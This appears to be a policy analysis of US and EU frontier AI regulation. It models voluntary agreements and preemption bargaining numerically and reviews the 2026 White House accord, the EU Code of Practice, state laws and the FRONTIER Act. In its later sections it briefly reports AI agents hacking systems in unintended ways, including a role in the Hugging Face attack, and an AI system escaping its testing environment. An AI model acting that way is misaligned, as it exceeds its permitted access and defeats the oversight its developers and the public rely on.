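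In a simplified AI version, a law would impose a stringency of 10 on a developer, at a cost of 30. Under a voluntary measure, the developer can choose the cheapest way to reach the goal, so each unit of stringency costs it 2 instead of 3. If p is 0.2, refusing costs the developer 0.2 × 30 = 6 on average, so it will accept a voluntary stringency of up to 3. The regulator expects a stringency of 0.2 × 10 = 2 if it tries for a law, so it wants at least 2. If p is 0.6, the range acceptable to both is 6 to 9. The last column of the table shows the Nash solution, with the attempt at a law as the fallback.

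| Chance of a law (p) | Least the regulator accepts | Most the developer accepts | Nash solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2 | 3 | 2.5 |
| 0.4 | 4 | 6 | 5 |
| 0.6 | 6 | 9 | 7.5 |
| 0.8 | 8 | 12 | 10 |

If p is at least two thirds, the threat is strong enough that the developer will accept a voluntary measure of 10, as strict as the law itself. The regulator might still settle for less. Segerson and Miceli similarly find that a high enough p makes the best level of abatement for society possible but does not guarantee it.

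Both sides can gain from an agreement even if voluntary measures are no cheaper per unit. In *Negotiating a Voluntary Agreement when Firms Self-Regulate*, Fleckinger and Glachant (2010) assume that each extra unit of abatement costs more than the last. If a stringency of s costs the developer 0.3s², a law at 10 still costs 30, but the first few points cost little. With p at 0.2, the developer would accept a stringency of about 4.5 to avoid the risk of a law at 10. An agreement also saves the regulator the effort of getting a bill through the legislature, so the regulator may accept a little less.

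These examples assume that the developer keeps its promise. If the developer intends to keep it but the regulator sees only an even chance that it will, a promise of 3 is worth 1.5 to the regulator, which would rather try for the law. A stronger threat brings a bigger promise but does not make it more believable. With these numbers, the regulator will accept the promise only if it thinks the developer is at least two-thirds likely to comply, however high p is.

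The strength of the threat depends on who can block the law. Segerson and Miceli treat the probability of legislation, p, as given. *Voluntary Agreements under Endogenous Legislative Threats* (Glachant 2003) derives it from a contest between a green lobby and a polluters' lobby. For a federal AI law, p also depends on the president and on the senators needed to end debate or override a veto. A strict bill with no chance of surviving a veto adds little to the background threat, however many House members support it.

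Governments can use other threats too. The Global Network Initiative's *Diffuse and Informal Interventions in AI Development* describes "jawboning", in which officials threaten regulatory action or withhold benefits to make companies change their models. Such pressure doesn't always promote safety. In his ultimatum to Anthropic, Hegseth tried to remove limits, and no legislature had voted on what he demanded.

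### Free-riding among developers

When several firms face the same threat of a law, each would like the others to make the sacrifice that prevents it. Segerson and Miceli find that this can make an agreement less likely. In *Voluntary Agreements with Industries*, Dawson and Segerson (2000) find that an agreement can still be reached when firms will face an emissions tax unless the industry as a whole meets a target. Some firms have an incentive to take part even though the rest free-ride.

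Suppose six developers each expect to lose 18 if talks with the regulator fail, and the regulator will drop its bill if four of them adopt a measure costing 10. Once exactly four have agreed, none of them wants to leave, because a developer that left would save 10 but lose 18. The other two also avoid the law, without adopting the measure.

This may be tolerable for pollution if four clean factories reduce the total enough. It's less reassuring for AI, because a single careless developer could cause a catastrophe that the other five had worked to prevent. A regulator worried about this risk would have to insist that every developer join, which would let any one of them block the agreement by refusing.

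### When a promise forestalls a law

So far p has not depended on what companies do before the talks, but a company may act early to make a law less likely. *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 1998) models firms that first choose a voluntary measure. Citizens then decide whether to spend time and money campaigning for a law. The firms can prevent a campaign by offering just enough that citizens would gain nothing from starting one.

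Whether the public benefits depends on what the voluntary measure would do to a later campaign. Say that a campaign would bring a law of stringency 6 and cost citizens 3, so that it is worth 3 to them if the firms have done nothing. Two cases then give opposite answers:

- The legislature would add to the voluntary measure, so that each voluntary point raises the final stringency by 0.4. Firms must offer 5 to prevent a campaign, since campaigning would then bring 6 + 2 − 3 = 5. Citizens get 5 instead of 3.
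- The voluntary measure would persuade legislators that the problem was mostly solved, so that each voluntary point lowers the final stringency by 0.5. Firms need offer only 2, since campaigning would then bring 6 − 1 − 3 = 2. Citizens get 2 instead of 3.

Maxwell and colleagues show that the public gains, as in the first case, if one side's lobbying has little effect on how well the other side's works. Even then, the rule may be weaker. In the example, citizens gain by avoiding the campaign, but stringency falls from 6 to 5. A safety group that thinks the lost point of stringency might prevent a catastrophe would not consider that an improvement.

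If campaigning cost 6 or more in the example, citizens would stay out of politics even without an offer, so firms would have no reason to make one. As campaigning gets cheaper, firms must offer more, and at some point they may prefer to offer nothing and fight the bill. Maxwell and colleagues therefore warn that government subsidies for consumer advocates can backfire.

The economists tested the theory that organised citizens make a law more likely and so make firms more careful, using data on 17 toxic chemicals that US firms could legally release. Total releases fell by 40 per cent from 1987 to 1992, after a federal law made companies report them. Releases per dollar of output were lower in states where more people belonged to conservation groups, even after the economists allowed for the possibility that pollution affects membership. This fits the theory but doesn't rule out other explanations,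 such as pressure from investors, and there are no comparable figures from before 1987. If the theory is right, the incident reports that California requires could have a similar effect on AI developers, by making it easier for outsiders to learn what has gone wrong.

Fleckinger and Glachant consider a regulator that can work to make a law more likely. In the earlier example, suppose the regulator chooses the probability of a law, p, at a cost to itself of 10p² points. If the developer has done nothing, the regulator does best with p = 0.5, and the developer will accept an agreement of up to 7.5. If the developer first adopts a measure of 2.5 voluntarily, the regulator has less to gain from a law and chooses p = 0.375. Refusing an agreement then costs the developer about 14.4 on average instead of 15, so acting early slightly lowers the most it will accept, to about 7.2.

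The same early measure helps the public if no agreement is available and the regulator can only try to pass a law. Expected stringency rises from 5 to about 5.3 because the measure of 2.5 stays in place if the bill fails. The regulator also spends less effort. Fleckinger and Glachant find more generally that self-regulation improves welfare when legislation is the regulator's only tool, but reduces it when a negotiated agreement follows. They add that the result changes if the regulator can affect how strict the law is but not how likely it is to pass.

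Experiments suggest that modest promises reduce the demand for law. In *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018) presented voters, activists and government officials with voluntary environmental programmes. Relatively modest programmes made all three groups less inclined to seek strict regulation, and the effect was strongest when every company in an industry had joined. The effect on activists and officials is striking because they might be expected to recognise an attempt to forestall regulation.

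Acting early also carries a risk for the company. *Self-Regulation and Regulatory Discretion* (Lyon and Maxwell, 2016) points out that if a law passes anyway, regulators may demand more from firms that have shown they can do more. A developer that voluntarily runs expensive tests shows lawmakers that such tests are practical.

### The White House accord

The six companies that signed the White House accord in September 2026 promised four layers of control, from monitoring during training to a board committee. The text, as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, also commits each company to ensuring that its models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". That clause directly addresses the accidents of the previous summer.

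The accord does not create a common government-appointed auditor or specify a single testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. The companies are to meet regularly to set standards themselves. A developer can therefore choose its own auditor, and two developers could pass audits that tested different things.

The accord creates no new legal duty, though President Trump called it "morally binding". According to the text quoted by The Western Journal, lawmakers or regulators might later make the four steps compulsory. Arnold & Porter note that such voluntary commitments can gradually shape what people regard as reasonable conduct, even for companies that did not sign. If courts came to treat the four steps as reasonable conduct, a developer without an external auditor might find it harder to show that it had been careful.

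*Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) reports that oversight falls to the Super Intelligence Force, which Clayton leads and which includes Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. The force's stated purpose, according to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?*, is to coordinate federal efforts to keep America in the lead, which is different from holding companies to their promises.

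When the administration's AI task force met the companies on December 3, they set the following dates, according to CNA:

| Date | What the companies agreed to |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team and hire an external auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a process for putting internal controls in place |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
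| January 31, 2027 | "Aim to" have an independent board committee review compliance |

Outsiders will be able to check whether a company has hired an auditor, but they will find it harder to judge the minimum standards unless the companies publish them.

The background-threat model predicts a promise that requires little of the companies, because the threat of a law was weak in September. Trump rejects calls to slow AI development, and he could veto any bill. The accord does seem to require little, at least of Anthropic and OpenAI, which had already promised to give outside evaluators permanent access. But fear of a law may not have been the main motive. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta said the controls should give people more confidence in the technology, which is a reason to sign even if no law is coming.

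The threat grew in November, when Democrats won both chambers of Congress, and the companies accepted dates a month later. This fits the model, but it is weak evidence, since any serious plan would have needed dates. It would be stronger evidence if the companies accepted published audit results or a common auditor while a frontier AI bill was moving through Congress.

The accord could also make such a bill less likely. Zuckerberg described the signatories as the leaders of "every major American lab", and Malhotra and colleagues found the largest effect when membership was industry-wide. In the earlier example of House leaders and the Senate, senators who came to see the accord as equivalent to a law at 2 would accept a bill only up to 4, instead of 5.

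### The EU's Code of Practice

In the European Union, the law came before the voluntary code. The AI Act sets broad duties for providers of general-purpose models, and a voluntary Code of Practice describes how to meet them. The Commission's AI Office began the drafting in September 2024 with nearly a thousand participants from companies, universities, civil society and elsewhere. Independent experts chaired the working groups and revised the text through three drafts. The Commission published the final version on July 10, 2025, more than two months late.

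Developers had a reason to cooperate with drafting the code, because blocking it would not have preserved the status quo. Under Article 56 of the AI Act, the Commission could impose common rules itself if the code was not ready by August 2025 or the AI Office found it inadequate. Developers also had their own workshops with the drafters, and campaigners complained that these gave developers privileged access.

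The code has three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety chapter applies only to the most capable models. It requires their developers to write a safety framework, assess risks such as biological weapons and loss of control, normally use independent external evaluators, and report serious incidents.

By August 2025 about two dozen companies had signed the whole code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety chapter and called the copyright chapter overreach. Meta did not sign any of the code, and its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said it created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the act.

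The Commission says it will focus on whether companies that sign the code follow it, and that these companies will have a lighter administrative burden and more legal certainty. Companies that don't sign must show in some other way that they comply with the act, and can expect more requests for information. The Commission must take commitments under the code into account when setting a fine, though following the code is not conclusive proof of compliance.

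The Commission cannot punish a company for refusing to sign the code, but since August 2026 it has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models for breaching the act, by up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €100 billion, the maximum is €3 billion. If following the code would cost such a company €60 million more than its own method of compliance, signing pays when it lowers the chance of the maximum fine by more than two percentage points.

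A company has more to gain from an agreed way of complying if it expects the law to apply on time. This may explain why most large Western developers signed the code even though many disliked parts of the act. In early July 2025, Mistral joined more than forty European companies in asking for a two-year pause in applying the act. The Commission refused, and Mistral signed the code within days of its publication.

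Meta and xAI signed the White House accord in full, but neither signed the full European code. The model can explain this without assuming that their attitude to safety differed between the two, since the accord requires less and lets them choose the standards. Their refusals in Europe also show the limits of a background threat. A company that thinks it can comply with the law in its own way, or win in court, has little to fear from declining the voluntary version.

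### Early rules or industry's own terms

Voluntary standards can produce workable rules before legislators know what to require. In 2023, without new statutes, the Biden administration obtained commitments from AI companies on safety before release, cybersecurity and watermarking, and Britain arranged for its safety institute to test leading models before launch. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, argues that statutes in this field become outdated quickly. He notes that several legal thresholds based on the computing power used in training would not have covered the first "reasoning" models, which gained much of their ability from later training. A voluntary standard can change as soon as its members agree. If it works, legislators can copy it, as California did when it required large developers to publish and follow safety frameworks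 similar to those some already had.

Yew and Judge (2025) read the same history differently in *Anti-Regulatory AI*, arguing that companies use safety practices as "mechanisms of change" that steer regulators away from binding rules and towards voluntary standards that industry controls. Their examples include Amodei's 2024 response to a California safety bill, in which he argued against legislating too prescriptively too soon because AI evaluation was still young. In 2023 OpenAI had likewise urged the government to focus on helping evaluation methods mature. Because the companies run most of the evaluations, waiting for better ones leaves them as the main technical authority on when a law is justified.

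Yew and Judge do not claim the practices are useless. A company can sincerely believe an argument that also serves its interests, and evaluation methods really were immature in 2023. The argument becomes less convincing if companies keep making it as the methods improve, or if they oppose laws that would only require tests they already run.

The same pledge can reduce risk this year and make a stricter law less likely next year. This trade-off is worse for the public if the pledge has no end date and the companies alone decide whether they have kept it. Europe's code avoids part of that problem because the act stays in force whatever the signatories do. The accord has no such federal law behind it, so its effect on risk depends more on whether the companies carry it out.

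### Certification in return for legal protection

Governments can also reward developers for accepting a voluntary standard. Ball proposes that the government authorise private bodies to certify frontier developers that meet a heightened standard of care. Developers could choose whether to apply, and those certified would be protected from tort claims (civil lawsuits for harm) over customers' misuse of their models. The certificate would cover the whole company, including its internal models and research practices, because individual models change too quickly. Certifiers could also pass safety information between developers, who might violate antitrust law by sharing it directly.

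The reward is worth only as much to a developer as the lawsuits it prevents would have cost. If a developer expects misuse claims to cost it 12, and each unit of strictness in the certified standard costs it 2, it will accept a strictness of up to 6. If it expects claims to cost only 2, because it thinks courts will rarely hold it responsible for what customers do, it will accept no more than 1. A legislature that wanted strict certification would therefore do well to make developers clearly liable for misuse first.

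People harmed by misuse would lose a possible claim against a certified developer, so the arrangement benefits the public only if certification prevents enough harm to make up for that loss. Ball would let several certifiers compete on cost, technical standards and methods of checking compliance. Competition could reveal which methods work, but developers would have a reason to choose the most lenient certifier that still brought legal protection. Ball's safeguards against this would depend on officials being willing to discipline a certifier popular with the industry.

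## State laws, federal law and preemption

A frontier developer that refuses every voluntary scheme in the United States must still obey state laws. Developers would like Congress to preempt those laws, and since 2025 much of the federal bargaining over frontier AI has been about what they should have to accept in return.

### Floors, ceilings, moratoriums and savings clauses

The US Constitution makes federal law supreme over conflicting state law, but Congress can choose how much state law to displace. Its main tools are:

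- A floor, which is a federal minimum that lets stricter state laws stand. If Congress gave developers 15 days to report a serious incident, New York could keep its 72-hour deadline.
- A ceiling, which displaces stricter state laws. The same federal deadline of 15 days would then replace New York's.
- A moratorium, which bans state rules for a period, with or without a federal rule in their place. Congress could bar states from enforcing AI safety laws until 2036 and pass none of its own.
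- A savings clause, which lists state laws that survive. A federal law on AI audits might let states go on protecting children from harmful chatbots.

A draft bill that Senator Marsha Blackburn released in March 2026 combined several approaches to preemption. It would preempt certain state AI rules but let states adopt stronger protections than its own, and it included a broad savings clause. Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes To AI Liability* (2026) warned companies not to assume they could retire their state compliance programmes, even though the draft's stated goal was a single federal rulebook.

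Courts decide what a preemption clause covers, so small differences in wording matter. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Preemption* (2019) gives an example from aviation. When Congress deregulated airlines in 1978, it barred states from passing laws "relating to a price, route, or service" of an airline. The Supreme Court later held that this clause stopped states from using consumer-protection law against deceptive fare advertisements. Congress used similar words for trucking in 1994 but added "with respect to the transportation of property". The Court said that phrase "massively" narrowed the clause.

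The Supreme Court used to presume that Congress did not mean to displace state law unless it said so clearly. In 2016 it dropped that presumption for statutes with an express preemption clause. A federal statute can also displace state law that its preemption clause does not cover. In *Geier v. American Honda Motor Co.* (2000), the Court held that federal car-safety rules blocked certain lawsuits outside the clause because those lawsuits conflicted with federal aims. If Congress wants a federal AI law to set only a minimum standard, it would do well to state in the law that stricter state rules do not conflict with it.

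### Why industry asks for federal rules

Companies that would rather have no regulation may still prefer one federal rule to many state rules. In 1985 the legal scholars Donald Elliott, Bruce Ackerman and John Millian used this idea to explain the first significant federal air pollution laws. They argued that car makers and the soft coal industry, threatened with inconsistent and increasingly strict state laws, had sought uniform federal standards to replace them. In 1967 Congress barred states from setting their own emission standards for new cars, but it exempted California, which had acted first, so the car makers never got complete uniformity.

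DeShazo and Freeman, in *Timing and form of federal regulation* (2007), call this "defensive preemption" and apply it to climate change. They argue that state climate laws drove industry to ask Congress for a federal ceiling but left environmentalists unsatisfied, so environmentalists went to Congress too. DeShazo and Freeman call this convergence "hitting the regulatory sweet spot". They also note that states themselves may want a federal floor, either because pollution crosses their borders or because they fear other states will cut standards to attract business. Catastrophic AI risks also cross state borders.

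DeShazo and Freeman expected federal climate legislation to include a cap-and-trade system, in which companies buy and sell a limited number of emission permits. The House passed such a bill in 2009, but the Senate did not. Defensive preemption can explain why an industry starts asking for a federal law, but the law may not pass even when both sides want one.

How much should developers be willing to concede in exchange for a federal ceiling? Suppose a rule's burden on a developer, measured in points, equals its stringency. Complying with each additional state's version adds 1 point, because the forms, definitions and deadlines differ. The strictest state law has a stringency of 6.

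| States with their own law | Developer's cost without a federal law | Would it support a federal ceiling at 7? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | No |
| 3 | 8 | Yes |
| 10 | 15 | Yes |

With three state laws, a federal ceiling at 7 would be stricter than any of them but would still lower the developer's cost from 8 to 7. A federal floor at 5 would raise the cost to 9, because all three state laws would stay in force and the federal rule would be a fourth version to comply with. On these numbers, developers should accept substantial duties in return for a ceiling and oppose a floor.

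Laws that states might pass later also affect which federal ceiling the two sides would accept. Suppose there is an even chance that one of the three states will soon raise its rule to 9. Without a federal law, safety groups then expect a stringency of 7.5, so they should refuse a ceiling at 7. The developer's expected cost rises to 9.5, because compliance would cost it either 8 or 11. The two sides can still agree on a ceiling anywhere from 7.5 to 9.5.

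### The laws states have passed

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act will follow on January 1, 2027. Both require large frontier developers (those with annual revenue above $500 million) to follow a published safety framework and report critical safety incidents. California also requires these developers to send the state a summary, normally every three months, of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally. California also passed laws on AI auditing in 2026.

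The Illinois legislature passed SB 315, its own version of the California and New York laws, shortly before the first bipartisan federal draft appeared in June 2026. IAPP's *A view from DC* described the timing as "probably not a coincidence".

California's AB 2013 also requires developers to publish summaries of their training data, and SB 942 includes rules on watermarking AI-generated content.

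Some state bills have failed. In Utah, Representative Doug Fiefia's HB 286 covered safety plans and incident reports, and would also have required child-protection plans for chatbots with a million monthly users that minors could foreseeably reach. In February 2026 the White House told the leader of Utah's Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The bill had cleared a House committee without dissent but died in the Senate. In June Fiefia beat a sitting state senator in the Republican primary by 69.5 to 30.5 per cent, so he may be able to try again as a senator.

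Developers will probably face more state laws. Lau and colleagues report that Democrats took full control of six more state governments in November. Andy Jung of TechFreedom, a technology policy group, had warned in May that "the longer you wait, the harder it gets to do preemption" (Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Debate In Congress’s Hands* (2026)).

### What developers would owe and what states would lose

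| Proposal | What developers would owe | What states would lose | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten-year moratorium, 2025 | Nothing | AI laws, for ten years | Senate removed it 99–1 in July 2025 |
| Defence-bill attempt, November 2025 | Nothing | Power to regulate AI | Failed |
| Great American AI Act draft, June 2026 | Safety frameworks, audits every six months, incident reports | Laws specifically regulating AI development, for three years | Sponsors split it into separate bills |
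| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Safety frameworks, yearly audits, incident reports; licensed verifiers for the biggest developers; obedience to emergency orders | Laws on catastrophic-risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports, with no end date | Went to committee; Trahan began rewriting it |
| Senate talks, September 2026 | A duty of care, with tests by government auditors | Enforcement of laws on certain AI risks | Terms still open in mid-September |
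| Anthropic's draft, October 2026 | Checks by registered evaluators; court-ordered blocks in narrow cases | Some laws on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reports | Anthropic promised to rewrite part of it |
| Trahan's outline, November 2026 | FRONTIER Act duties, wider incident reports, and audits of AI used to build new AI | Only laws less protective than the federal one | Her co-author had not joined |

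The 2025 proposals would have blocked state AI laws without offering states federal protection in return. When Republicans tried to add a ban on state AI rules to the annual defence bill, the consumer group Public Citizen asked for a federal floor instead, according to Common Dreams' *Trump Calls for GOP to Ram Through AI Regulation Ban* (2025). Opposition came from both parties. Chip Roy, a conservative Republican congressman from Texas, later called federal preemption a "non-starter" (Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*).

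#### The June 2026 draft

Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released the Great American AI Act in June 2026. Developers that broke its safety requirements would have faced fines of up to $1 million a day. Trahan's office said the bill would "federalize" the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois, although its text did not distinguish this from preempting them (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). State attorneys general could still have enforced the federal standards.

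Trade associations were willing to accept these duties. *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) lists the Business Software Alliance and the Information Technology Industry Council among the draft's supporters. Its critics included Public Citizen, Public Knowledge (a consumer group) and the AFL-CIO (the main US trade union federation). The co-chairs of a House Democratic commission on AI said the draft could not be the basis for productive dialogue.

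On June 16, a group of 203 state legislators asked Congress to remove the preemption clause. Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026) counts 104 Democrats, 98 Republicans and one independent among them. The legislators expected technology companies to use the clause in court against state measures generally. The sponsors had tried to prevent this by exempting laws about how people use or deploy AI. But a rule that a chatbot must refuse certain requests could be about either deployment or training, and a developer would have a reason to argue that it is about training.

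#### The FRONTIER Act

Seven weeks later the sponsors introduced the safety provisions as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925). They had narrowed its preemption clause after hearing from critics. Public Knowledge now supported the bill, according to a press release archived by Capitol Releases. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called it "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced, in any jurisdiction", though he still saw flaws (Capitol Releases). Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), which had campaigned against preemption in Trahan's home state, considered the bill an improvement that still needed critical changes (ARI, *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, 2026).

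The text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sets out three levels of duty:

- Every company that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations would have to publish a report on the model's capabilities and risks when deploying it, and report critical safety incidents.
- "Large" developers would also have to publish a safety framework, comply with it and pay for an independent audit every year. A developer is large if, over the previous three years, it took in more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development.
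- "Very large" developers, with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the same period, would also need a licensed verification organisation to assess whether their safeguards were adequate. Safeguards are adequate if the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risks.

These thresholds would cover some developers that state laws treat as small. A start-up that spent $2 billion on training and took in $100 million over three years would count as large under the federal bill but not under California or New York law.

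The bill sets time limits on the secretary of commerce's power to suspend models that pose an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last at most 45 days. A final order would last 90 days, and the secretary could renew it only with a new finding based on current facts. Breaking an order could cost a developer $10 million a day. In return, developers would get some protection, because no other federal official, including the president, could restrict a model on those grounds by any other route. The Institute for Law & AI had criticised the existing alternative, in which officials might rely on powers of doubtful legality and give the company no due process.

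Section 9(b) would bar states from adopting or enforcing any law that imposes "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: disclosure about catastrophic risks, outside audits and incident reporting. States could still enforce general laws that do not target AI developers, regulate the use of AI, protect minors and set rules for their own purchases. This preemption is much narrower than the June draft's, but it has no expiry date, while the June draft's would have ended after three years.

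The clause has other problems:

- The meaning of "new" is unclear. Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026) says the clause is aimed at laws such as SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315. California could still argue that duties it imposed before the federal act are not new.
- Section 9 does not delay preemption, but developers would have at least a year to publish their federal safety frameworks. California might therefore lose the power to enforce its framework requirement before the federal one applied.
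- Preemption covers reports of safety incidents involving any AI model, while the federal duty to report applies only to developers of frontier models. A state could not fill the gap by requiring smaller developers to report that they had lost control of a model.
- The Commerce Department could raise the computing and spending thresholds but not lower them. If better methods made dangerous models cheaper to train, the department could not extend the act to cover them, and states would have limited power to do so.

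Congress could fix most of these problems without giving up a national standard. For instance, it could delay preemption until the federal duties take effect and limit it to developers that are subject to those duties.

#### The Senate talks

In September Senate Majority Leader John Thune, Commerce Committee chairman Ted Cruz and Democratic Senator Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a different bill. It would have given developers a duty of care to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks, according to Reuters' *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*. The government would probably have been able to block unsafe models, subject to a challenge in federal court. The bill would have barred states from enforcing their own laws on certain risks, such as AI that helps someone design a biological weapon.

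The commerce secretary could also have demanded proof that a developer was taking reasonable precautions, and sent government auditors to test its products. Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) could not determine what would count as "reasonable". A duty of care can keep up with technology better than a fixed list of tests, but developers would have to wait for officials or judges to say what it requires. The article reports that President Trump said existing powers were adequate, which suggested he would not sign such a bill.

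#### Anthropic's draft

On October 16 Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reports that the bill would preempt state laws in roughly the same three areas as the FRONTIER Act but require less of developers. Evaluators would only have to register with the Commerce Department, and would not need a licence or have to meet a quality standard. Bullock predicted that evaluators would compete to offer the least demanding checks at the lowest price.

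Anthropic's draft would also change the venue for stopping a dangerous model. Under the FRONTIER Act, the secretary could suspend a model immediately, and the developer would have to contest the order while it was in force. Under Anthropic's draft, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court before it could block a model. If the court took three weeks to decide, the model would stay available in the meantime.

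The draft angered safety advocates, including Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, who said it made him "viscerally angry". Anthropic replied that its preemption wording was "not precise enough" and that it would rewrite it. The company does have a reasonable argument for involving a judge, because a secretary of commerce could abuse a power to suspend models. Only two months earlier, a court had found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic. The FRONTIER Act offers little protection against such abuse at first. A developer could ask the secretary for a hearing on a provisional order, but no court could review the order until the secretary had issued a final one, except on constitutional claims. Congress could instead let the secretary act first and have a judge review the order within days, which would guard against abuse without leaving a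 dangerous model available in the meantime.

#### Trahan's rewrite

On November 19 Trahan released an outline that changed the FRONTIER Act's standards from a ceiling on state rules to a floor, which would let states set stricter ones. According to Lau and colleagues, the new version would also require disclosure and audits when AI systems help build new models with little human involvement. Obernolte had not signed on to the changes, and the full text had not appeared by the end of November. If the outgoing Congress does not pass the bill, it will expire in January and Trahan would have to reintroduce it.

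With a federal floor, someone also has to decide which laws are more protective, a question that Broadband Breakfast raises. Suppose the federal act gives developers 15 days to report a wide range of incidents, while a state gives them 72 hours but covers only incidents that cause injury. The state law has a stricter deadline but covers fewer incidents. A court comparing the laws as a whole would have to decide whether the deadline or the coverage matters more. Congress could avoid this problem by specifying that each requirement be compared separately. Developers would then have to report incidents that cause injury within 72 hours and other incidents covered by the federal act within 15 days.

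### Did state laws raise the price?

Proposals for federal preemption included no concessions in return in 2025. By July 2026, after three states had passed frontier AI laws, they included audits, fines and emergency orders. This fits the theory that a better fallback lets lawmakers demand more, as in the earlier Nash example. The trade associations' support for the June draft also fits, since they accepted duties that many companies would normally resist.

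But other things changed as well. In July 2025, before California enacted SB 53, the Senate rejected the moratorium that offered nothing in return, so it already lacked the votes to preempt state laws without concessions. Obernolte then spent months looking for a Democrat to join him. According to the Institute for Law & AI, Trahan wrote that the announcement of Anthropic's Mythos model, with its advanced cyber capabilities, persuaded her. Her account suggests that she was moved by fear of AI rather than by a better fallback.

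Between June and July, the sponsors narrowed preemption from all laws on AI development to three subjects. State law had changed little in that time, so criticism from outside groups more likely explains the revision. The summer's AI incidents probably had little effect on it, because OpenAI discovered its agents' role in the Hugging Face attack only days before the bill was introduced. The incidents may have helped the bill win support afterwards. Erin Houchin, one of its Republican sponsors, cited an AI system's escape from its testing environment when she explained why developers should have to report such incidents (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan).

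Anthropic's October draft required less of developers than the FRONTIER Act had in July, although state laws were no weaker and the public was more worried. The obvious difference is that Anthropic is a developer, and a developer's first offer will usually be lower than a legislator's. A fair test of the theory would therefore have to compare offers from the same side.

In the November rewrite, Trahan added duties but stopped offering preemption. This is even harder to explain if state laws simply led Democrats to demand more in return for preemption, because they should then have kept offering it. The election had given her party the House, and she no longer needed Obernolte to pass a bill there. Axios had predicted in June that a Democratic House would prefer the party's own framework to her bipartisan deal.

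A ceiling may return once the bill needs votes from Senate Republicans and the president's signature. If it does, the floor would be an opening position that Democrats could trade for stricter federal duties. Jung (2026), in *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*, argues that preempting state AI laws will take bipartisan compromise even if all three branches of government support it.

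None of these proposals had become law by the start of December, so they show what people asked for and offered, but not what they would finally accept. There is fairly good evidence that state laws led industry to negotiate, but weak evidence that they caused any particular increase in developers' duties. The evidence for such an increase would be stronger if more states passed frontier AI laws in 2027 and industry then accepted stricter duties from the same Congress.

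### The case for one national rule

A model that can help someone build a biological weapon endangers people in every state, wherever its developer trained it. The federal government has classified knowledge about such weapons, AI safety researchers in the Commerce Department and the power to stop a release nationwide. Most states have few people who could judge a developer's tests. Different state rules can also waste effort, since safety engineers who must prepare three versions of the same report have less time to fix the model. California accepts part of this argument for uniform rules within its own borders, where SB 53 stops cities and counties from passing their own rules on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk.

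This is a good case for a strong federal law but a weaker one for a ceiling, because federal experts could also test models for biological risks under a floor. The duplication is limited so far, since California and New York use the same definition of a frontier developer and ask for similar documents. California's law also lets a state agency accept compliance with a federal incident-reporting rule that is at least as strict as the state's. States could reduce duplication further by accepting one another's reports.

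Industry's figures are weak evidence of how much the differences between state laws cost. The Computer & Communications Industry Association estimates that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. But Broadband Breakfast reports that about $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, based on the association's assumptions. The estimate also covers state AI laws in general. Laws on hiring software or medical chatbots might slow adoption, but a requirement that a few very large companies publish safety plans is much less likely to.

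The case for a ceiling would be stronger if state laws began to conflict. A developer can meet both a 15-day deadline and a 72-hour deadline by reporting within 72 hours. But if one state required it to publish the results of dangerous-capability tests and another required it to keep them secret, it could not comply with both. Congress could resolve such conflicts one at a time, but if there were many, a single rule might be simpler.

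### The case for state authority

Congress has not passed a frontier AI law, but states have, and their laws give Congress a model. Hendrix, citing the law firm DLA Piper, notes that the frontier provisions of the June draft appear to draw on the laws of California, New York and Illinois. States can also avoid repeating each other's mistakes, whereas a mistake in a federal ceiling applies everywhere until Congress corrects it.

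State laws are also insurance against weak federal enforcement. Suppose the federal rule has a stringency of 7, but there is a 30 per cent chance that the administration will not enforce it. Suppose also that state laws have a stringency of 6 and that states do enforce them.

| Arrangement | Expected stringency |
|---|---|
| State laws alone | 6 |
| Federal ceiling | 0.7 × 7 = 4.9 |
| Federal floor | 0.7 × 7 + 0.3 × 6 = 6.7 |

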